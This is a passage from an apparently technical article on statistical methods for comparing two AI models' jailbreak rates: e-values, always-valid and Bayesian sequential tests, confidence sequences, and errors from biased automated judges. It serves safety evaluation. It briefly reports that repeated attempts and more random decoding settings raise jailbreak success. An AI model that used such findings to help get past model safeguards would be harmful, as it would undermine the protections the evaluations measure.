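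Evaluators can add data after a test ends. Grünwald and colleagues imagine a first trial that ends with an e-value of 18, which is promising but not quite enough. Another research group then runs a second trial, perhaps because of that result, with its own sample size and bets. The two groups multiply their e-values, and the false-win guarantee still holds. In the running example, the evaluator who finished with 9.4 needs a new batch with an e-value of at least 2.14 to reach the threshold, and an independent laboratory could supply it a year later.

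To multiply in the e-value from a new batch, the evaluator must use new results and set her bets before they arrive. She can't multiply two e-values from the same responses, because that would count the same evidence twice, but she can average them if she decides to do so beforehand. Ordinary p-values can't be combined as freely. Standard methods exist, but Turner and colleagues note that Fisher's method, for example, fails if the decision to run the second test depended on the first.

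### Spreading the bet over many gaps

An evaluator who doesn't want to name particular rates can use Robbins's mixture sequential probability ratio test, which considers a range of possible gaps between the two models' rates. Johari and colleagues adopted it for web experiments. For each possible gap, the test divides the probability of the data if that gap were real by their probability if there were no gap. It then averages these ratios, giving more weight to the gaps the evaluator considers more likely, and rejects the null hypothesis when the average reaches 1/α.

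With two streams of yes-or-no results, the unknown shared rate makes the exact calculation awkward. Johari and colleagues replace it with a normal approximation. If d is the observed gap, V is the square of its standard error, and the weights follow a normal curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ, the average has a simple formula:

Λ = √(V/(V + τ²)) × exp[d²τ²/(2V(V + τ²))].

The square-root factor is below 1, which lowers the statistic to account for averaging over a range of possible gaps. The exponential factor grows as the observed gap increases relative to its standard error.

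In the running example at 500 prompts, d is 4 points and the standard error is about 1.9 points. If the evaluator sets τ to 4 points, Λ is about 2.6. Even the best τ in hindsight would have given only 2.7. Both values are well below the 9.4 from the specific bet, partly because the mixture is two-sided and partly because it puts weight on gaps of 1 point and 10 points, which did not fit the data.

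Converting the rule into a threshold for z also shows how strict it is. With τ at 4 points and rates near 10%, the evaluator needs a z of about 3.7 at 100 prompts, 3.1 at 500 and 3.0 at 1,000. The threshold then rises slowly, reaching about 3.6 at 100,000 prompts, because it must keep growing if she can look at the results any number of times. With five planned looks, the threshold at 500 prompts is 2.41 under Pocock's rule and 2.04 under O'Brien and Fleming's.

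In exchange, the mixture test has power one, meaning that an evaluator with unlimited prompts will eventually detect any difference between the models, however small. If the models don't differ, she will probably never get a significant result and will have to decide when to give up. She can stop at any time without affecting the guarantee.

The test's average length is not very sensitive to the choice of τ. In simulations by Johari and colleagues, setting τ wrong by a factor of 10 lengthened the average test by less than 5%, and a factor of 1,000 roughly doubled it. The normal approximation is a more serious weakness for safety work. It suits websites with thousands of clicks, but it is unreliable for an evaluator who starts checking results after three or four jailbreaks. That evaluator would do better with the exact bets of Turner and colleagues.

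Johari and colleagues also defined the always-valid p-value, so that people used to p-values could keep reading them. Write p at T for the value shown when the evaluator stops. Under the null hypothesis it must satisfy

P(p at T ≤ s) ≤ s

for every s between 0 and 1 and every stopping rule that relies only on the data so far. An ordinary p-value satisfies this only when T is fixed. For the mixture test, the always-valid p-value is 1 divided by the highest Λ so far (or 1, if Λ has never exceeded 1), so it can fall or stay level but never rise. At 500 prompts in the running example it can be no higher than about 0.38.

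Publishing this p-value lets readers apply their own standards. A regulator who accepts a 1% risk of a false win and a developer who accepts 10% can both use it, and neither needs to know how the evaluator decided when to stop. But they do have to trust that she chose τ before she saw the data.

### Intervals that hold at every look

For a release decision, the size of the gap between the two models' rates usually matters more than whether it is exactly zero. A confidence sequence gives an interval for the gap after every prompt, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true gap. Calculating hundreds of ordinary 95% intervals does not give this guarantee.

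To get a confidence sequence, the evaluator tests every possible gap and keeps those she has not rejected. With the normal mixture and τ at 4 points, the interval at 500 prompts runs from B being 1.8 points worse to 9.8 points better. The interval from a single planned test ran from 0.3 to 7.7 points better.

*Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (Turner and Grünwald, 2022) extends the two-proportion e-value to null hypotheses in which the two rates differ. This gives exact confidence intervals and an always-valid non-inferiority test. Suppose A is the new model and the margin is 10 points. The null hypothesis is that A's jailbreak rate is at least 10 points higher than B's. The evaluator again bets on rates of 12% for A and 8% for B, so she expects A to be worse, but by less than the margin.

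She can no longer divide by the midpoint, because equal rates are not part of this null hypothesis. Instead she finds the pair of rates within it that would be hardest to tell apart from her own, as measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how quickly data distinguish two sets of probabilities. Turner and Grünwald show that this pair lies on the boundary, where the gap is exactly 10 points. If a and b are A's and B's rates there, they satisfy a = b + 0.10 and

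(a − 0.12)/(a(1 − a)) + (b − 0.08)/(b(1 − b)) = 0.

The solution is close to 16.2% and 6.2%. Dividing by these rates gives multipliers of 0.74 for a jailbreak of A and 1.29 for a jailbreak of B. The directions have reversed, because a jailbreak of A now supports the null hypothesis she is trying to reject.

E reaches about 46 at 400 prompts and 121 at 500, so A passes, and the evaluator could have stopped by the fourth look. With a margin of 5 points, E is only about 1.1 at 500 prompts. Her bet is that A is 4 points worse, and with 500 prompts she can hardly distinguish that from 5 points worse. She would need far more data or a wider margin, chosen in advance.

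If she repeats the calculation for every possible gap and keeps those for which E has stayed below 20, she has an exact confidence sequence. With the fixed bets of 12% and 8%, the gaps that remain after 500 prompts range from B being 0.6 points worse to 8.7 points better. This interval is almost as narrow as the one from Pocock's rule with five looks, but only because the bets were so accurate. When the evaluator has no good guess, Turner and Grünwald recommend learning the bets from earlier results, and the intervals would then usually be wider.

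She can also discard any gap that an earlier interval excluded, since the guarantee covers all the intervals together. Turner and Grünwald call the result a running intersection and find that it narrows the intervals slightly. If every possible gap has been excluded, either the intervals have missed the true gap, which has at most a 5% chance of happening, or one of the assumptions is wrong. For example, the developer may have updated the model halfway through the evaluation.

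A confidence sequence remains valid even if the evaluator stops because B is far ahead, so she can report the interval at that point. However, the observed gap is still likely to exaggerate B's lead.

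## The Bayesian case that the stopping rule does not matter

An always-valid test lets the evaluator stop whenever she likes, but she needs stronger evidence to declare a winner. Many Bayesian statisticians think she shouldn't need stronger evidence. In their view, 60 jailbreaks in 500 prompts for A and 40 in 500 for B provide the same evidence whether she had planned on 500 prompts per model, stopped because B was ahead, or ran out of money.

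### The likelihood principle

The argument starts from the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results for given true rates. If A's true rate is a, B's is b and the responses are independent, the likelihood of the results in the running example is

a⁶⁰(1 − a)⁴⁴⁰ × b⁴⁰(1 − b)⁴⁶⁰.

According to the likelihood principle, this function contains all the evidence the results provide about a and b. Multiplying it by a constant doesn't change that evidence, because only the ratios between its values at different pairs of rates matter.

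A stopping rule introduces such a constant. Suppose the evaluator decides after each batch whether to send another. The probability of the whole evaluation is the formula above multiplied by the probability that she would continue after each of the first four batches and stop after the fifth. Her decisions depend on the results she has seen and not on the true rates, which she doesn't know. The extra factor is therefore the same for every a and b and cancels.

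In *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research* (1963), Edwards, Lindman and Savage conclude that a researcher doesn't need a plan for stopping. She may stop when she is tired, when the telephone interrupts her, or when she has a casual impression that the data are sufficient. Berger and Wolpert, in *The Likelihood Principle* (1988), state more formally that the reason for stopping "should be irrelevant to evidentiary conclusions".

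P-values violate the likelihood principle because they depend on results that never occurred. In the running example, the same responses give a p-value of 0.035 for a single planned test and about 0.045 for the last of five looks under O'Brien and Fleming's rule. In *Sequential Medical Trials*, a review of a book by Armitage, Anscombe (1963) argued that a procedure's error rates are the wrong basis for interpreting data and that statisticians should follow that principle instead.

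### The running example with uniform priors

A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior, a probability distribution for the true rates before any results arrive. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the posterior, the distribution for those rates after the results arrive.

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, under which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally probable. With a separate uniform prior for each model, the posteriors after 500 prompts are beta distributions with parameters 61 and 441 for A, and 41 and 461 for B. Each parameter is the number of jailbreaks or refusals plus 1. From these posteriors, the evaluator can calculate the probability that A's rate is higher.

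| Prompts per model | Probability that A's rate is higher | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92% | 0.079 |
| 200 | 95% | 0.048 |
| 300 | 96% | 0.040 |
| 400 | 97% | 0.030 |
| 500 | 98% | 0.018 |

The middle column gives the probability most people want to know, and a Bayesian would report 98% at the end without correcting for the four earlier looks. But each probability is almost exactly 1 minus the one-sided p-value. So an evaluator who stops once the probability passes 97.5% for either model follows nearly the same rule as one who stops when z passes 1.96 in either direction. If the two models are equally safe, each evaluator will wrongly declare one safer about 14% of the time over five looks.

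### What the 98% guarantees

Bayesians can reply that this calculation considers only equally safe models, while the evaluator's prior covers every possible pair of rates. Suppose the true rates in many evaluations followed the uniform priors. Among the evaluations that ended with a 98% probability that A's rate was higher, A's rate would be higher in 98%, whatever stopping rule the evaluators used. Statisticians call such probabilities calibrated. Exactly equal rates don't affect this calibration, because the uniform priors give them a probability of zero.

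This guarantee is only as good as the prior, and uniform priors describe jailbreak rates badly. They imply that two models differ by 33 points on average, with only an 8% chance of a gap of 4 points or less. Under these priors, it would be favorable to risk $11 to win $1 by betting that the gap is more than 4 points, but few people would take that bet on a new model and its predecessor.

A more realistic prior weakens the conclusion. If the evaluator expects gaps to follow a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the probability after 500 prompts that A's rate is higher is about 94%, rather than 98%.

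A good prior also reduces exaggerated leads. If B's true lead is 4 points and B wins at the first look, the observed lead averages about 10.5 points. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 4 points would shrink that to about 4.9, but uniform priors would shrink it only to 10.3.

### Bayes factors

An evaluator who thinks that two models may be equally safe can give that possibility its own share of the prior. She then calculates a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if the rates differ divided by their probability if the rates are equal. Bayes' theorem gives

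posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

To calculate the two probabilities, she has to state what rates she would expect in each case. One default, from a set that Gunel and Dickey proposed in 1974, uses separate uniform priors if the rates differ and a single uniform prior for the shared rate if they are equal. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the Bayes factor for the running example is

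C(1000, 100)/[C(500, 60) × C(500, 40)] × 1001/501² ≈ 0.44.

A Bayes factor below 1 favours equal rates. If the evaluator began with even odds, she would now think there was a 70% chance that the rates are equal. The earlier 98% still holds, but only if the rates differ. The Bayes factor is low because separate uniform priors lead her to expect a large gap, and the observed gap of 4 points fits equal rates better.

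A more specific alternative reverses the conclusion. If she tests the hypothesis that the rates are 12% and 8% against the hypothesis that both are 10%, the Bayes factor is 9.4 in favor of the first. Starting from even odds, that gives a 90% chance that the rates are 12% and 8%. The choice of prior can matter far more than the stopping rule, so an evaluator who reports a Bayes factor should also report the priors.

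### When a Bayes factor is also an e-value

The 9.4 is the same number that the always-valid test gave for the same bets. The two methods coincide whenever the null hypothesis is simple, meaning that it specifies the probability of every possible result. The average of the Bayes factor under such a null is the sum, over all possible results, of

(probability under the null) × (probability under the alternative)/(probability under the null).

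When we calculate the Bayes factor's expected value under the null, the null probabilities cancel, leaving the total probability under the alternative, which is 1. The Bayes factor is therefore an e-value and has the same guarantee under any stopping rule.

The paired comparison is an example, because its null hypothesis treats each prompt on which the models differ as a fair coin toss. The evaluator started with a 50% bet and updated it after each of these prompts, reaching an e-value of 9.8. This is exactly the Bayes factor for a uniform prior on the share of these prompts that go against A. A Bayesian with even prior odds would report a 91% chance that the models' rates differ, although 9.8 is below the always-valid test's threshold of 20.

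The unpaired null hypothesis is composite because the two models could share any rate from 0% to 100%. An e-value must average at most 1 at each of those rates. A Bayes factor only has to average 1 over the prior for the shared rate, so its average can exceed 1 at some rates if it is below 1 at others. With 500 prompts per model, the default Bayes factor above averages about 0.40 if both true rates are 10% and about 1.95 if both are 50%.

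Turner and colleagues found that neither of the two versions in the Gunel–Dickey family that apply to their setting is a valid e-value. One is the version above, and the other treats all four cells of the two-by-two table as random counts with no fixed total. They set aside two more versions that don't match data arriving in blocks. Their own test resembles a Bayes factor, but it divides by the probability at the midpoint of the two bets instead of averaging over a prior for the shared rate.

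If a Bayes factor fails this check, an evaluator who stops when it reaches 20 can't use Ville's inequality to guarantee a 5% limit on false wins, although the actual rate of false wins may still be below 5%. In the running example, the rates are near 10%, where the average is well below 1, but she would need to know in advance that the shared rate was in that range.

### The dispute over web experiments

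*Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (Deng, Lu and Chen, 2016) is the best-known defence of Bayesian optional stopping in web testing. It proves that posterior odds keep their meaning under any stopping rule that uses only past and present data. The paper's intuitive argument starts with a huge number of simulated tests, half with a real difference and half without. A sequence of results with a Bayes factor of 9 turns up nine times as often in tests with a real difference as in tests without one. The stopping rule depends only on the sequence, so it stops tests with that sequence at the same point in both groups, and the ratio is still 9 to 1.

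They checked this with 100,000 simulated tests of whether an average was 0 or 0.2, each with up to 100 observations. The true average was 0 in half the tests, and the rule was to declare a difference when the Bayes factor passed 9.

| Rule | False wins when there was no difference | Power | Share of declared differences that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test once, after 100 observations | 1.8% | 46.5% | 3.7% |
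| Stop as soon as the Bayes factor passes 9 | 6.0% | 59.9% | 9% |

Early stopping more than tripled the risk of falsely declaring a difference. But in both cases, at most one in ten declared differences was false, as odds of 9 to 1 imply. When the rule also allowed stopping in favour of no difference, tests averaged about 55 observations.

The two sides control different error rates. Deng and colleagues control the false discovery rate, which is the share of declared winners that are false, rather than the risk of a false win. They recommend it for companies running many low-stakes experiments, and think the risk of a false win matters more when a single mistake could be very harmful, as in a clinical trial. Releasing a model that is easier to jailbreak seems closer to the clinical trial.

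The false discovery rate also depends on how often real differences occur. Suppose only one comparison in ten involved a real difference, but the evaluator still assumed even odds. By the rates in the table, about 26% of her declared differences would be false if she tested once, and about 47% if she stopped early. Deng and colleagues therefore advise learning the prior from past experiments, and report that for most web metrics the prior odds of a real change are below 20%. At prior odds of one to five, the Bayes factor of 2.6 from Johari and colleagues' mixture test, which uses a normal prior on the gap, would leave only a 34% chance of a real difference.

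Some practices remain invalid even for a Bayesian with the right prior. Deng and colleagues warn against searching a finished test for the moment when the result looked best. They also object to repeatedly changing a feature and testing it until one test succeeds, while ignoring the earlier failures. A developer who kept retraining and testing a model until it beat its predecessor would be making the same mistake.

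Another response accepts the theorem but limits what it means in practice. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder had made an earlier version of the argument by simulating tests with true effects drawn from the prior. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeated his simulations and confirmed that the posterior odds were calibrated under optional stopping. They then fixed the true effects at specific plausible values, since nobody expects real effects to follow a default prior.

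One of their experiments compared two proportions, as a jailbreak evaluation does. They simulated surveys of 100 men and 100 women, in which support for the Democrats was either 50% in both groups or 45% among men and 55% among women. The default Bayes factors roughly matched the true odds when the sample size was fixed, but no longer did with optional stopping. In a smaller experiment, they drew the true percentages from the default priors instead, and the Bayes factors were calibrated again.

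Another problem is that the default priors depend on the sampling plan, which the likelihood principle was supposed to make irrelevant. Gunel and Dickey's priors come in four versions, and the researcher chooses among them according to which totals she fixed in advance.

De Heide and Grünwald exempt researchers whose priors express beliefs they would bet on. They tested this by offering a bet to several Bayesians who used a common default prior for the bias of a coin. The bet paid 11 cents if the chance of heads was within 1 percentage point of 0% or 100%, and cost a dollar if it was within 1 point of 50%. Under that prior, the bet is a good one, but most declined. Even a sincere prior is somewhat vague, and de Heide and Grünwald's simulations suggest that errors in it matter more when the researcher stops early.

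The theorem therefore offers limited reassurance to safety evaluators. A large website can learn its prior from thousands of past experiments, but a developer may have only a few comparable pairs of models, tested with different prompts. Patra and Jha treat coherence given a prior and validity at any stopping time as separate guarantees. An evaluator who reports a posterior probability has only the first unless her method also provides the second.

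### Bayesian tools for AI evaluations

Software for AI evaluations differs on whether to use Bayesian methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a toolkit that uses conventional confidence intervals, and leaves a Bayesian version for future work. The paper acknowledges that Bayesian methods are attractive for small samples and that people already misread confidence intervals as posterior probabilities.

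The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has adopted Bayesian methods to analyse evaluation data, not to decide when to stop collecting it. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a framework for hierarchical models, which handle data with several levels, such as repeated responses to each prompt and groups of related prompts. Its stated aims are to measure uncertainty in variable outputs, represent the structure of complex evaluations, and cope with the high cost of testing advanced systems. Its documentation describes software for analysing evaluation logs once the user has explored and understood the data. AISI has a separate tool, optstop, designed for deciding when to stop collecting data.

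A hierarchical model can learn part of its prior from the data, so the result depends less on a default prior. For example, an evaluator who has tested 30 models can estimate how much their jailbreak rates usually differ. If she has tested only A and B, she has just one difference to learn from, so her conclusion still depends heavily on how large a difference she expected.

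## The view that measurement errors matter more than stopping rules

Every method so far starts from the same counts, 60 jailbreaks for A and 40 for B. The methods differ in how they measure the strength of that evidence, but all assume that the two counts measure the same thing and that the judge marked the responses correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that published comparisons often violate both assumptions. In such cases, even a test with perfect control of false wins can certify a meaningless difference.

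They set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it must make sense to compare the two true rates. A drug trial fails this condition if it compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients it enrolls. The second, measurement validity, is that the observed rates must be good estimates of the true rates. To check either condition, the evaluator has to specify what counts as a success, which harmful requests she cares about, and what the attacker may do, including how many attempts he gets.

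### One attempt or many

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta. The new method succeeded on 89% of prompts and the older one on 31%. But the researchers had collected 392 responses per prompt for the new method and used the most promising one, while the older method got a single response. If each response has an independent chance p of being a jailbreak, the chance of at least one jailbreak in K responses is

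1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p at 1% and K at 392, that is 98%. The extra attempts alone could therefore explain much of the gap.

The new method also varied the model's decoding settings, which control how randomly it picks words. To separate the two effects, Chouldechova and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from the public MaliciousInstruct set and collected 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings. The single-response success rate stayed near 20%, except under the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made success less likely for many requests, but for others it raised the chance from almost zero to a small one, which can make at least one success in 49 attempts probable. On a smaller Llama model, the single-response rate also rose more noticeably, so the settings can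 matter even without repeated attempts.

Allowing several attempts per prompt can reverse a ranking. Suppose 12% of prompts always jailbreak model A and the rest never do, while every prompt has an independent 8% chance of jailbreaking model B on each attempt. With one attempt per prompt, B looks safer. If a prompt counts as a jailbreak when any of ten attempts succeeds, A's rate is still 12%, but B's is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. Real models fall between these extremes. The single-attempt rate is more relevant to users who ask once, and the ten-attempt rate to attackers who can keep trying.

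### Two kinds of early stopping

"Early stopping" can mean that an attack makes no further attempts on a prompt after its first success, or that an evaluator ends the whole comparison after the first significant lead. These two practices cause different problems.

When the attack stops at its first success, the evaluator learns only whether any attempt worked, so she is measuring the success rate for up to K attempts. This is fine if she reports K and uses the same K for both models. Each prompt still contributes a single 1 or 0, and a test planned for 500 prompts is still valid. If she recorded all K responses separately, she could not treat them as independent. But suppose two equally safe models each have a 1% chance of failing on any response, and she makes up to ten attempts per prompt on A but only one on B. A's rate will be about 9.6% and B's will be 1%. An always-valid test would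 not help, because the two true rates are different.

Stopping at the first significant lead doesn't change the models' true rates, but it raises the risk of falsely declaring a winner. Group sequential and always-valid tests correct for this risk but not for measurement errors.

### A judge that misreads one model

Suppose A and B both have a true jailbreak rate of 8%. B refuses in one sentence, while A repeats the request and explains at length why it is dangerous, and the judge sometimes mistakes the explanation for help. The judge catches every real jailbreak and makes no mistakes on B, but it wrongly flags 20 of A's 460 safe responses. The evaluator therefore counts 60 jailbreaks for A and 40 for B, as in the running example.

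The judge is right about 96% of A's responses and all of B's. If it keeps making errors at these rates, testing more prompts only makes the false result more convincing, even though most people would consider this accuracy excellent.

| Prompts per model | z, if the observed rates are 12% and 8% | p-value | Chance of declaring B safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.11 | 0.035 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 2.98 | 0.003 | 85% |
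| 2,000 | 4.22 | 0.00002 | 99% |
| 5,000 | 6.67 | below 0.000000001 | nearly 100% |

These figures are for a single planned test with an alpha of 5%. The test correctly detects that the judge flags A more often, but the evaluator wants to know whether A is jailbroken more often. The other methods fail in the same way. With bets of 12% and 8%, the e-value would grow from 9.4 at 500 prompts to almost 90 at 1,000. A Bayesian who trusted the judge would become nearly certain that B was safer.

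Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If the judge catches a share TPR of real jailbreaks (the true positive rate) and wrongly flags a share FPR of safe responses (the false positive rate), then on average

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

A judge can have the same overall accuracy on two models and still make equal jailbreak rates look different. In their example, both models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the observed rates average 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge catches 76% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flags 16% of safe responses for the first model, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

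If TPR and FPR are the same for both models, equally safe models have equal observed rates, and the test keeps its guarantee against false wins. But it loses power, because the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, and false flags add noise. This loss of power matters most when jailbreaks are rare. Suppose a developer cuts the true rate from 1% to 0.5%, and the judge catches every jailbreak but wrongly flags 1% of safe responses. The observed rate falls from about 2% to 1.5%, and detecting the change takes more than twice as many prompts as it would with a perfect judge.

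### How unreliable real judges are

Judges misread some models more than others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often marked one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge put the success rate of an attack at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language-model judge put the rates at 64% and 36%, which reverses the ranking.

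In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters when the responses stay the same. They used Garak, an open-source tool that sends attacks to a model and counts the successes, to collect about 23,000 responses from three models. Garak's own judges, which mostly look for fixed phrases or patterns, disagreed with a language-model judge on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories. In six of those categories, they disagreed on more than half. A third judge, which matched a person's marks on 93% of 200 responses, agreed with Garak's judges 72% of the time and with the language-model judge 89%. Erez and colleagues estimate that reported success rates could be off by up to 33 points in either direction.

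They also found that this uncertainty depended mainly on the type of attack and hardly at all on the model. If that is right, much of the error would cancel when an evaluator compares two models on the same attacks. But they seem to have pooled all three models to calculate one error rate per attack category, which would itself produce part of this pattern.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives more direct evidence that errors depend on the model. It compares four widely used safety judges with human labels on four models' responses under five kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers sent undisguised harmful requests, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27-B's.

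These figures make the judges look worse than they would in an ordinary evaluation, because people marked only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. This left out the plain refusals that are easiest to mark. It also means the study cannot show how many jailbreaks that first judge missed. The judges struggled with borderline responses, and using a panel of them does not reliably fix this, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

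False flags inflate the measured jailbreak rate more when an attack gets many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently each time, a model that never complies will appear to fail on 39% of prompts after 50 attempts. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after a correction for false flags. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

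Some instability is random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models with 7 to 12 billion parameters changed their decision to refuse across repeated runs at an average rate of 7.8% under the least random setting and 19.4% under a more random one. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found, on only ten prompts, that requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points, and that the drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge. Random variation threatens a comparison less than a judge that misclassifies one model's responses, because it favours neither model if it affects both equally, and more data reduces its effect.

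Measurement errors can also come from the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten "harmful" requests about political activities, taken from a published set, with the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one request and clearly would not for two, and that the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests only asked whether the model could do something. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe, even if the judge marks every response correctly.

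### Why the evaluator needs both repairs

Chouldechova and colleagues accept that sampling error matters. In their drug example, they would want at least a significance test before calling a treatment better. But they object that such a test accounts only for chance.

Which problem is larger depends on the number of prompts. The judge that misreads A in the example adds 4 points to A's rate on average, whatever the sample size. Luck can easily move the gap by 8 points with 100 prompts per model, by about 4 with 500, and by only about 1 with 5,000. So luck is the larger problem with 100 prompts, and the judge's error is larger with 5,000. Even if people marked every response perfectly, checking the results five times at the usual threshold and stopping at the first win would still produce a false win about 14% of the time.

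Before paying for human marking, she can work out how biased the judge would have to be to explain the whole gap. In the running example, the result is fragile because the judge would only have to wrongly flag 4.3% of A's safe responses and none of B's. In AISI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra (29%) with GPT-5.6 Sol (6%), the judges would have had to wrongly flag about a quarter of the Astra runs that should not have been flagged, and none of Sol's. That seems unlikely, since people had checked the grading.

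When judge error could explain the gap, she can have people label a random sample of each model's responses and use those labels to correct the judge's rates. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose people label 100 of A's 500 responses. The judge flagged 12 of them, but only eight are real jailbreaks. The judge's rate is 4 points too high in this sample, so she lowers A's overall rate from 12% to 8%. If the judge and the people agree on all 100 of B's responses, B's rate stays at 8% and the gap disappears.

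This correction is needed even when the judge usually agrees with people. In simulations with yes-or-no marks, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* found that tests on uncorrected marks could produce false wins about 37% of the time even when Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.81. Researchers often call that level "almost perfect". The correction brought false wins back to about 5%, as long as the human-marked sample was random. The paper recommends at least 30 human marks per model, on responses not used to tune the judge.

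The correction has a price, because 500 corrected responses are less informative than 500 that people have marked. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* gives the equivalent number of human marks as

h/(1 − ρ²(1 − h/N)),

where h is the number of responses that people marked, N is the total, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones. For A, h is 100, N is 500 and ρ² is about 0.64, so the evaluator has the equivalent of about 205 human marks. The 95% interval for the corrected gap extends about 4.4 points either side of zero, compared with 3.4 if people had marked everything. Even 4.4 is a little optimistic, because the formula treats the judge as perfect on B after only 100 agreements. Correcting for the judge therefore leaves the evaluator with more sampling error to control.

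Another method keeps the judge's marks and adjusts the threshold. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether one model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of safe responses. For a model exactly at the limit, the judge would on average flag 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5% of responses. A model passes if its flagged rate is far enough below 13.5% to allow for random error in the evaluation and in the estimates of the judge's error rates. They show that this test can have more power than a test that uses only the human marks, but only if the judge is good enough. To compare two models this way, an evaluator would need separate estimates of the judge's error rates for each model.

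People may also be tempted to stop early because human marks are expensive and arrive gradually. Three papers from 2026 combine a correction for the judge's errors with an always-valid guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) constructs confidence sequences from the marks of possibly biased judges and a randomly chosen set of human marks. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) applies the same idea to deciding whether to accept a new version of a model, and uses the judge to choose which responses people should mark. It cites a result that this kind of correction reduces the number of human marks needed by at most half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. *Who Drifted* (2026) covers long-running evaluations, during which the judge itself may change.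 Its always-valid monitor uses human marks to determine whether a shift in the results comes from the judge or from the system under evaluation.

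## How many prompts each method needs

Suppose the judge is accurate and the true jailbreak rates are 12% for model A and 8% for model B. The evaluator wants to show that B is safer, so she uses a one-sided test with an alpha of 5%. If she tests only once, she needs about 695 prompts per model for 80% power.

If she wants to be able to stop at any time, the number depends on how fast her e-value grows. With bets on the true rates, each pair of results (one from A and one from B) raises the natural logarithm of E on average by

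0.12 ln 1.200 + 0.88 ln 0.978 + 0.08 ln 0.800 + 0.92 ln 1.022 ≈ 0.0045.

She can declare B the winner when E reaches 20, and ln 20 is about 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by 0.0045 gives an average of roughly 670 pairs. The true average is nearer 690, because the jailbreak that takes E past 20 usually takes it slightly above 20. Turner and colleagues cite a 1961 result by Leo Breiman that no other bets would lower this average.

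The 670 prompts are an average length, while 695 is the length that gives an 80% chance of success, so we can't conclude from these figures that the freedom to stop early requires no extra prompts.

### Average length and 80% power

Always-valid tests of the same two models vary widely in length. Half finish within about 530 pairs, but one in ten needs more than about 1,350. The single test would find the difference 80% of the time with 695 pairs, but E has reached 20 by then only about 65% of the time. An evaluator who wants 80% power must be prepared to send up to about 990 prompts to each model. If she stops every test at that limit, the average length falls to about 580 pairs, because the limit cuts off the longest tests.

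The table compares this with a single test and with five planned looks under O'Brien and Fleming's rule, adjusted for a one-sided test. All three have 80% power, and the sequential figures are approximate.

| Method | Average prompts per model | Most she may need |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 695 | 695 |
| Five planned looks | 560 | 725 |
| Always-valid test with correct bets | 580 | 990 |

Planned looks do better than the always-valid test on both measures. If the models are equally safe, she will nearly always reach the maximum, and the always-valid test then needs over 40% more prompts than a single test. However, the always-valid test lets her check the results whenever she likes and continue past 990 prompts if she gets more money.

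The difference is clearer when the number of prompts is fixed. With 500 prompts per model, the single test has about 68% power and the always-valid test about 47%.

### What a wrong guess costs

These figures assume that she bet on exactly the right rates. The next table shows the results of other bets when the true rates are still 12% and 8%.

| Bet on A and B | Average gain in ln E per pair | Average pairs to reach 20 |
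|---|---|---|
| 12% and 8% | 0.0045 | 670 |
| 11% and 9% | 0.0033 | 900 |
| 13% and 7% | 0.0033 | 910 |
| 22% and 18% | 0.0034 | 870 |
| 14% and 6% | −0.0005 | usually never |

Betting on half the true gap lengthens the test by about a third, but betting on twice the true gap makes the test useless, because her losses on jailbreaks of B cancel her gains on jailbreaks of A. So if she can keep collecting data, she should bet on the smallest gap that would matter to her. Turner and colleagues show that with such a bet, evidence grows at least as fast, on average, when the true gap is larger than the one she bet on.

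Early stopping saves many prompts when the true gap is larger than the evaluator expected. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol found rates of 29% and 6%. Assuming for simplicity that the runs were independent, an evaluator who had bet on 12% and 8% would have finished after about 70 pairs on average, while a fixed plan designed for 12% and 8% would have used all 695. Betting on the correct rates would have lowered the average to just over 30 pairs.

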